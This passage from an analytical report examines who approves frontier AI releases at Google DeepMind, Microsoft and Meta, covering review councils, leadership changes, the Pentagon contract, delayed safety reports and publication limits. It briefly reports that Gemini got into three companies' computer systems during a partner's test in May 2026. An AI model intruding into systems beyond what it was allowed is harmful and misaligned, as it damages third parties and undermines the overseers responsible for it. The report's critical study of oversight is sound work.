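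An earlier version, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve a plan for handling a model that had set off an early-warning alert. Google gave three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The wording let Google choose among them, but an outsider at least knew which bodies to ask about. Version 3.1 names none of the three. The reason may be innocent, since a company that often reorganises would have to keep amending a document that named its committees.

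The framework's firmest commitment is in its section on misuse, where Google promises that external deployments will "take place only after" the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Under California's Senate Bill 53, Google could face legal trouble if it released a dangerous model without that approval. But Google does not define the governance function, so it could arguably comply by giving the job to one executive.

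### Which bodies approve and which advise

Google has described four bodies with a part in reviewing its most advanced AI.

| Body | Chair or members | Role | Date of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not published | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluates projects and advises teams | April 2025; still listed in March 2026 |
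| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures | April 2025 |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors; chair not published | Makes recommendations to management and the board | February 2026 |

The two safety councils work together. Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, leads the one that studies the risks of AGI and recommends precautions (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*). Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for using AI. Under the earlier framework, either council could be asked to approve a response plan, so they may have had more authority than their usual descriptions suggest.

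It is not certain that both councils still exist. Google left them out of its February 2026 list of governance forums, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* still named the Responsibility and Safety Council and its two chairs in March, so the omission did not mean that Google had abolished that council. The evidence for Legg's council is older. All the evidence for both councils predates the changes of August and September 2026, which may have altered who attends these councils and whom they report to.

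The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members, including Alphabet directors who could vote as board members to delay a model. The council itself only gives advice, mostly on long-term questions such as how to spread AGI's benefits and set international standards. It could still be useful in a dispute, because a director who heard about a problem there could raise it with the full board. Google has not published a rule requiring managers to bring a disputed launch to the council.

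### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

Until April 2023, DeepMind and Google Brain were separate laboratories that sometimes competed for the same computing power. Pichai then merged them into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep up in the AI race, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pichai said it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Google also promised that the new unit would build more capable systems more safely.

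The merger gave Hassabis far more influence over Google's main AI models and made his laboratory responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT. In October 2024 Google also moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*. From then on, one organisation trained the model, ran its best-known product and housed the forum that approved the model's release.

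Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on August 5, 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, would lead the laboratory as a senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that DeepMind did not get a new chief executive.

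Kavukcuoglu therefore answers for the launch schedule and runs the laboratory whose forum can refuse a launch. Unless the forum's members report to someone else, refusing a launch means saying no to their own boss. The schedule was already slipping when he took over. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Engineers blamed Google's failure to put coding first, so the delays are little evidence about its safety reviews, but they are a reason he might be impatient with another delay. In November he told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

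Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the lab's independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Research autonomy may protect a scientist who wants to publish an awkward finding about Gemini, but it doesn't determine who has the final say in a dispute about a launch.

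Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. He is co-founding a public benefit corporation, with Alphabet among its investors. Google's reviewers make release decisions inside a public company. In an interview with *The New York Times* that Nolan summarised, Dean said that being outside one would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

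### Whether the chair has formal power

Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. A chair normally leads a board of directors, but Google DeepMind is a division and has no board, so the title alone does not give him the power to block a release.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a power to stop a release in his message. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research". Hassabis said he was handing over his day-to-day operational responsibilities and would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders.

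The laboratory's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has a board of directors. If Hassabis chaired it, he would have the ordinary powers of a director, and a casting vote if the company's articles gave him one. Those powers would be of little use against an owner that can remove him, and Google could also release a model through another of its companies.

Demis Hassabis probably has more informal power than formal power. He co-founded DeepMind, won a Nobel Prize for its work and can speak directly to Pichai. If he publicly opposed a launch, or resigned over one, Google would have to explain its decision to its researchers, and rivals would quickly offer them jobs. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the day he stepped aside, though Dean's departure may have caused much of the fall. Threatening to resign works best when done rarely, so it is a poor substitute for a vote on routine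 releases.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

In late August 2026, news leaked that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

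Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the move after seeing an internal email. According to Shopifreaks' summary of her report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups instead. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

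According to Darth Sahara's Russian account of the transfer, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that the team would keep its remit, access, computing power and headcount, and would still publish work outside the company. If Google keeps these promises, the team loses little at first. Informal access is harder to preserve. An evaluator who works alongside Gemini's engineers hears about a new training method in conversation, while one in another department may not learn of it until a nearly finished model arrives for testing.

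Google used the same reasoning in 2024 when it moved other responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, to DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said they were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

There is a case for separating the people who test a model from the people who build it. Banks do this with their risk departments, so that a trader's manager does not also manage the person who checks the trader's positions. The team no longer works for Kavukcuoglu, who would bear the consequences of a delay. This makes the team more independent, and critics of the transfer should give Google some credit.

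Global affairs is an odd place to find that independence, though. Its staff try to persuade governments that Google's products are safe and that proposed rules are unnecessary or badly designed. An alarming test result would make their work harder, particularly if a legislature were considering a new law at the time. The team no longer reports to a manager who wants to ship Gemini, but its new managers want to defend it. Moving the team to a risk or compliance department that reports to the board's audit committee would have avoided both problems. Instead, Pichai, who oversees both global affairs and DeepMind, has the final say in disputes between them.

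### Page and Brin's votes

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which has the legal power to delay any model. The board in turn depends on Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who both sit on it.

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin hold most of the Class B shares, which are not publicly traded. This has given them a little over half of all votes in recent years, though neither has a majority alone and together they own a much smaller part of the company.

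A short calculation shows how ten-vote shares produce this result. Suppose one group holds a fraction *x* of the voting shares, all of them with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The group has a majority if

10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

If there are as many non-voting shares as voting ones, and other people own all the non-voting shares, the group needs only about 4.5% of the company's shares for a majority of the votes. Alphabet's founders need somewhat more because other people hold some of the Class B stock.

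If they vote together, Page and Brin can elect every director. They could protect a chief executive who delayed Gemini for a year, even if other investors demanded his dismissal. Few listed companies could promise a cautious manager that much security. But Page and Brin could also replace a board that delayed a model they wanted released, and the other shareholders would not have the votes to stop them.

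Brin came out of retirement to help with Google's AI, and a DeepMind engineer told Nolan that he was "incredibly hands-on". Because Brin, a controlling shareholder, works among the engineers, he can learn of a problem without waiting for a report. A reviewer who refuses a Gemini release may also be refusing something Brin worked on.

### The five tests applied to Google

Google's forum is strongest on authority because it approves releases, which the advisory councils do not. Google has not published whether Pichai can overrule it, and neither the framework nor the February report removes a chief executive's usual power to do so. Google can keep training a model without approval, so the forum's first decision may come after the company has spent most of the money.

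Reviewers should have plenty of information by then. Argon's report alone is longer than many books. Google uses outside testers as well as its own, but much of the evidence still comes from people who built the model or work for its builders. Google has not said publicly whether the forum can order new tests, hear directly from an evaluator who disagrees with a summary, or wait past the planned launch date for an answer. These powers would matter more now that about 90 of the evaluators work in another organisation.

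The review bodies are weakest on independence. Their known leaders are Google executives or Alphabet directors, and none of the four bodies has a publicly documented seat for someone with no role at either company. Google has not published who appoints the forum's members, who can dismiss them, or whether their bonuses depend on launches. The framework allows outside experts to take part "as needed", which leaves Google to decide when they are needed.

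Google has more resources than almost any other developer. Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Mathur. Google does not publish the share of its computing power reserved for safety tests. The responsibility team has about 90 people, not counting safety researchers and security staff elsewhere in the company, so its size alone is weak evidence of whether Google tests Gemini enough. It would be more useful to know how long evaluators had with the finished version of Argon before its first release.

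The arrangements have also changed often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. Some of the changes, such as the tracked thresholds, made the rules stricter. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year and to have "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at each new version. It does not promise to seek outsiders' consent or give notice before weakening a rule. The Launch Review forum has even less protection. The framework does not mention it, so Google could replace it or narrow its remit without changing the published rules.

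## What happened when Google's safety commitments met its business interests?

Since the start of 2025 Google has dropped one well-known commitment, met another late, and signed a military contract over the objections of hundreds of its staff. It has also limited early access to its most powerful model so that outside experts could test it first. Few of these were decisions about whether to release a model, so they are better evidence about Google's senior managers than about its launch reviewers.

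### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made this pledge after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and Google abandoned the project. It then published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm.

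Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company replaced it with a promise of "responsible development and deployment", with human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new version in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead it. They thought democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the weapons and surveillance pledge, which Google had removed.

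The new principles replaced a ban with a test of "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". An employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer point to a sentence that rules it out, and must instead win an argument about benefits and risks with managers who may want the contract. Google also considers whether a customer needs custom research or only "general purpose, widely-available technology". Ordinary Gemini seems to fall into the second category, which would make an army's request for access easier to approve.

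Kollewe (2025) noted in *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons* that Google announced the change just before it reported lower-than-forecast earnings. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a company sets its earnings date well in advance and would not normally rewrite its principles over one quarter's results. Competition is a better explanation, because OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses a year earlier and governments were starting to spend heavily on AI.

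DeepMind had drafted rules against the same uses during its talks with Google about independence. Hassabis may have changed his mind since then, but he was also an executive announcing his employer's policy. Because Google could delete its own rule, a DeepMind founder's convictions did little to protect it.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google's work for the US military grew in steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all its personnel a chatbot based on Gemini. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work. The next step was to put Gemini on classified networks.

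In February, Anthropic had insisted on contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. More than 900 Google employees publicly asked their company to support Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Over 100 wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised mass surveillance that month. One DeepMind researcher said that senior managers repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

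On April 27, 2026, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Google signed the contract within hours. (One later account, by Nolan, has about 580 employees signing after the deal, but reports from that week put the letter first.)

Employees learned of the deal from news stories they shared in group chats. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note by Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, in that Monday's internal newsletter. Walker, whose organisation later took over DeepMind's responsibility team, wrote that Google supported the emerging consensus on lawful uses of AI. He did not mention that the company was about to sign a contract.

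#### What Google agreed to

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Their agreement states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that Google had no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. If he is right, the Pentagon could use Gemini for lawful mass surveillance without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person is involved between choosing a target and firing at it.

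Google also agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems in a similar deal in February, so Google seems to have accepted weaker terms.

The filters matter to Google's safety reviews as well as to the ethics of war, because reviewers count on refusal training and monitoring when they accept a model's remaining risk. Google can see little of what users do on a classified network, and it has promised to help change the filters if they interfere with the Pentagon's work. A safety case written for Gemini's ordinary customers would therefore have to change for the Pentagon. Google's Launch Review forum approves models, and this contract only added a customer, so the forum might never consider the difference.

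#### Why Google signed

The fee was small for Google. Reuters reported that such deals were worth up to $200 million for each laboratory, about a tenth of one percent of what Alphabet expects to spend in 2026. Google probably cared more about its other government business and about avoiding the treatment Anthropic received. Because Google is also a large cloud supplier, a quarrel with the Pentagon could have cost it sales unrelated to Gemini, a risk a stand-alone AI laboratory would not have faced.

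A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, called the agreement an extension of a contract from November. The spokesperson said Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Google told the public that it had limits on military use, then signed a Pentagon contract that probably does not let it enforce them. There is a decent argument for accepting the Pentagon's terms. In a democracy, courts and elected politicians decide what the armed forces may do, and few people would want a software company to veto a military operation. A refusal might also have achieved little. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the US Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, listed eight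 companies with agreements covering classified networks. But these are reasons to sell to the military without the supplier's own limits, which Google had said it kept.

#### Letters, a union and resignations

In May a group of DeepMind staff in London launched a union drive, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. They had been angry since Google dropped the weapons pledge, and the Pentagon deal finally prompted them to act. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have since disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

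Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, also resigned in June after months of lobbying inside the company. A Google director resigned over the military contracts the same month, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, left in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. He also considered current models "not robust enough" for such work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left that month too. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she left over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.

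Google answered that employees have dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. Those channels may let staff speak safely, but they do not require anyone to act on what staff say. Turner had tried to persuade people internally, and had even tried to enlist Dean, before he gave up.

In 2018, a protest was enough to end Google's work on Project Maven. The 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures. By then, rivals were ready to take the work, the government was willing to punish refusal, and Google had no written pledge for the protesters to quote.

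### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google's promises about reporting were more specific than its principles. In July 2023, it agreed at the White House to publish reports covering the safety tests and limitations of every major public model release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises in a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

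On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with the release, the document in which it normally describes how it built and tested a model. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, gave TechCrunch a different reason, saying that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card when the model went into full production.

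That would have been reasonable for a small trial, but days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". TIME reported the remark and the dates that follow. On April 16, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

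Google therefore seems to have tested the model on time and reported the tests late. This is a smaller failure than releasing an untested model, but for more than a month outsiders could not tell which had happened. If the April document had contained an alarming result, hundreds of millions of people would already have had access to the model.

Google took even longer to explain who else had tested the model. For months it did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had examined it. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns against rapid AI development, treats this silence as the clearest breach of the Seoul commitments. The group has a strong case. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model card, so Google could argue that a late one still counted, but it plainly had not explained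 the government's role in testing while it would not say whether there was one.

#### The lawmakers' letter

On August 29, 2025, PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind in which 60 members of the UK Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

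Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. It had earlier called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to Fortune. But in response to the letter, Google did tell TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that it had given the UK institute access only after the March release. The institute's findings therefore could not have affected the decision to launch.

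Other developers were also careless about safety reporting that year. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days late, and xAI had yet to publish one for Grok 4. Google had little reason to fear that customers would leave over a missing report, and it had reason to hurry because it was trying to show that it had caught up with OpenAI.

#### Gemini 3 and the November releases

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. Alongside the model's release in November 2025, it published a report explaining how it had tested the model against its capability thresholds and why it judged the release safe. Google says it also gave the UK institute early access and obtained assessments from the three companies that had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

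The lawmakers may deserve some of the credit, but regulation was arriving at the same time. California passed Senate Bill 53 that September. Since January 2026, the law has required Google and other large developers to publish a transparency report, previously voluntary, by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one.

The models Google released in November 2026 are harder to judge. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes the speed and abilities of Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen but does not mention a safety report for any of them. The reports may still exist, because Google publishes model cards separately and a marketing roundup would be an odd place for one. They matter most for Carbon, which Google calls its most powerful model for long and difficult projects, and for Hydrogen, which it put into Google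 Search worldwide within the month. With products as large as Search, DeepMind's parent company can bring a new model to a huge audience before outside researchers have had much time with it.

### Who knew about the Gemini test incident

In May 2026, Gemini got into three companies' computer systems while one of Google's partners was testing the model. Google confirmed this only in September, after press reports.

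How much blame Google deserves for the delay depends on when it found out. If the partner told it in May, Google kept quiet all summer while its executives publicly described their safety policies. If Google learned of the incident much later, its agreement with the partner was flawed, because a developer should require anyone who tests its models to report something like this immediately. Google's launch reviewers especially needed to know, because they would soon have to decide on Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies also needed to know, because they could not check for damage until somebody told them.

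Some delay would have been justified, because Google and its partner would have needed time to work out what had happened, warn the companies and close whatever gap the model had used. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, offers a benchmark for how long that should take. It normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The shortest possible gap between the test and the confirmation, from May 31 to September 1, is 93 days. The comparison is rough, because an intrusion is not a software flaw, but Google asks other companies to accept a deadline, and it disclosed this incident after a press report.

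Google may not have broken any explicit promise. At Seoul it agreed only to "work toward information sharing". Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition of such incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may fall outside it. Without a promise or legal duty to disclose, a company can decide whether to tell the public about an embarrassing test. In the summer of 2026, Google's flagship model was late and well-known researchers were leaving, so the company had more reason than usual to avoid bad news.

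### What DeepMind's scientists may publish

DeepMind built much of its reputation on open research, though this was more a tradition than a formal commitment. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing anything like Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

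A six-month embargo is easy to defend, because Google pays for the research and OpenAI built ChatGPT on an idea that Google had published. Secrecy can also help safety, since a published method is available to every competitor and to people who want to misuse it. Google's commercial interest and the cautious choice may partly coincide here.

That defence does not cover papers that make Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the work on OpenAI could have made Google look better by comparison, so some of the vetting may have been meant to avoid a public fight.

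These accounts are anonymous, and some came from people who had left. DeepMind still publishes a great deal. Google counted more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety in its report for 2024, but that total doesn't show what went unpublished. If the 2025 rules still apply, Google's promise that the relocated responsibility team could keep publishing may do little to protect a paper with an unwelcome result about Gemini.

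### When Google waited

The best public example of restraint is the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Google had strong commercial reasons to sell the model widely as soon as it could. In early September, Shao (2026) noted in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company was releasing small models at a record pace but had not yet released its flagship. Pichai told staff in August that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

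Google nonetheless restricted Argon's first release to vetted cybersecurity experts, citing the risk of misuse. Its Frontier Safety Framework is meant to produce decisions like this, and critics who fault Google for the late model card should also give it credit for the restriction.

The restriction probably cost Google little money, since the public waited two months at most. OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in the same weeks, so Google had fewer customers to lose by waiting. The early users were also potential buyers, and calling a cyber defence product "too powerful to release yet" is decent advertising. The US government's early-access programme may also have prompted some of the caution.

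Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro without releasing it, after missed deadlines that engineers had blamed on the company's neglect of coding. In August, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was still in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents. Safety reviewers may also have had concerns, but the decision shouldn't count as a victory for safety, because a model that trails its competitors is easy to hold back. Even a refusal on safety grounds would have been a weak test of the reviewers' power.

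### Which commitments held

Google kept its commitments best when doing so cost little and outsiders could check. Journalists could see how long the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was delayed, 60 lawmakers could complain about the delay, and a report costs very little compared with training a model. Google had the report ready for Gemini 3. The weapons pledge was also easy to check, but keeping it would have meant turning away a powerful customer, and Google could delete it without anyone's consent. The Seoul commitments were harder to abandon because Google had made them to governments, alongside its competitors.

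There is no public example of a Google reviewer blocking a release that the company's leaders wanted, though there may well be private ones. If the Launch Review forum turned down a model, the model's engineers would probably fix the problem and try again, and outsiders would see only a late launch with some other explanation. Doubtful approvals would be just as hard to see. The disputes that became public did so mostly because someone leaked, resigned or noticed a missing document, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often Google chooses caution over its business interests. Google could publish the number of releases the forum approved, delayed, restricted and refused each year without revealing any secrets.

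## How do Microsoft, Meta and xAI review their models?

At Microsoft and Meta, senior executives approve new frontier models, but xAI does not say who approves Grok. Like Google DeepMind, all three are embedded developers, so whoever approves a model works, directly or indirectly, for a chief executive who wants to sell it. Their best-documented failures came from products built around a model: a search engine test, a personal assistant and a chatbot's instructions. A review that covers only new models can miss all of these failures.

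### Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI and put OpenAI's models into its own products before it trained comparable models itself. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in further products. Part of the reviewers' job was to discover what a model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

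Reviewers on a joint board could see more than either company could alone, because OpenAI knew the model and Microsoft knew the product. But both companies stood to gain from a launch. Microsoft also ran the models on its own servers, so it could start a test without asking anyone at OpenAI.

Microsoft also has an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal AI rules and reviews especially sensitive uses. Microsoft set it up in 2019 in its legal and corporate affairs department, outside the teams that build products. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads it.

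Microsoft's ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members, worked more closely with the product teams. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had dismissed the last seven. When Microsoft cut most of the team in October 2022, a vice president told staff that chief executive Satya Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

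### The GPT-4 test in India

That same year, Microsoft bypassed the joint board and quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made the allegation in The New York Times in June 2024. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the story ran, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The company said the board had approved them later.

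The people in the test were using an unreleased frontier model, and approval after the fact could not protect them. Whoever started the test may have seen it as a routine Bing experiment, since search engineers constantly try changes on a small share of users. A clear rule that any use by the public counts as a deployment would have made such a misunderstanding less likely. British lawmakers asked Google for the same rule in 2025.

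### How Microsoft reviews its own models

Microsoft now trains its own models under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who pressed Google for an ethics body. He announced seven of these models in June 2026 (Suleyman, 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine*).

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for its most advanced models. Staff first screen a model with benchmarks for six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and repeat the screening at several points between early training and deployment. A model with frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its full abilities and rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with suitable safeguards, but must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or below before release.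 It promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, which goes further than Google's requirement of approval before release.

The "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, with reasons why the remaining risk is low or medium and the model's benefits outweigh it. They must also judge whether staff honestly tried to find out what the model could do.

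Microsoft doesn't name these officers or say who they report to, though executive officers normally answer to the chief executive, Nadella. It also doesn't limit who can be a delegate. A delegate from the legal department would be in a fairly good position to refuse Suleyman's team, but a delegate from that team would be judging a colleague's work.

Microsoft has also given the officers no thresholds for two of the five dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It says it is still researching how to test for them. A model could therefore worry its testers on either point without exceeding a written limit.

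Microsoft's framework has two useful protections. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside evaluators, and the framework is subject to independent internal audit and to oversight by the board. Neither Meta nor xAI promises an independent internal audit in its framework.

However, the framework probably would not have applied to the Indian test. It covers another developer's model only if Microsoft substantially retrains it, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft adds to Bing almost unchanged would instead be subject to OpenAI's own review and Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. The framework does not mention the joint board, so the board's present role is unclear. The ordinary rules may have improved. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, September 2026)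 reported that Microsoft had reorganised its Responsible AI Standard to treat models, platform services and applications as separate layers.

### Meta's Chief AI Officer

Meta gives the decision to Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, who also leads the lab that builds its models, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He reports to Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chief executive and chairman. In April 2026 the lab released Muse Spark, then its most powerful model, along with a new safety framework and a report on the model's safety tests (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026).

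In its earlier framework, Meta promised only to involve "senior decision-makers". Its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names two posts, the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under him. They rate a model's danger before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. After the team adds and tests safeguards, one of the two can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

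The text is somewhat unclear about whether the director can approve or refuse a model alone. One passage gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the director, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Under either reading, a director who wanted to refuse a model would be opposing a superior who had built it. Wang must also ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power, so the director's budget depends on him.

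Meta is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. All reports will ultimately go to Wang and the director, and to Meta's internal governance function. If an engineer reported that Wang had approved a dangerous model, Wang would therefore receive the report. Letting employees report directly to the board of directors would be safer.

The new framework is stricter in some ways. It adds loss of control to the dangers Meta tests for, and it requires a published report with each frontier release. But Meta also softened the rule that staff must stop developing a model at the critical level. Under the new heading, "Develop with Mitigations", work can continue if Meta judges the catastrophic risks to be within acceptable levels. Meta promises to guard such a model against theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

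Meta's framework also covers only catastrophes that would be new and either immediate or impossible to reverse. A chatbot that slowly harms teenagers or an assistant that leaks private messages falls outside it and goes through Meta's ordinary product reviews.

### Automated reviews and the chatbot guidelines

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. For years, human reviewers had checked new features for privacy problems and other harms. Under the plan, according to internal documents NPR obtained, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

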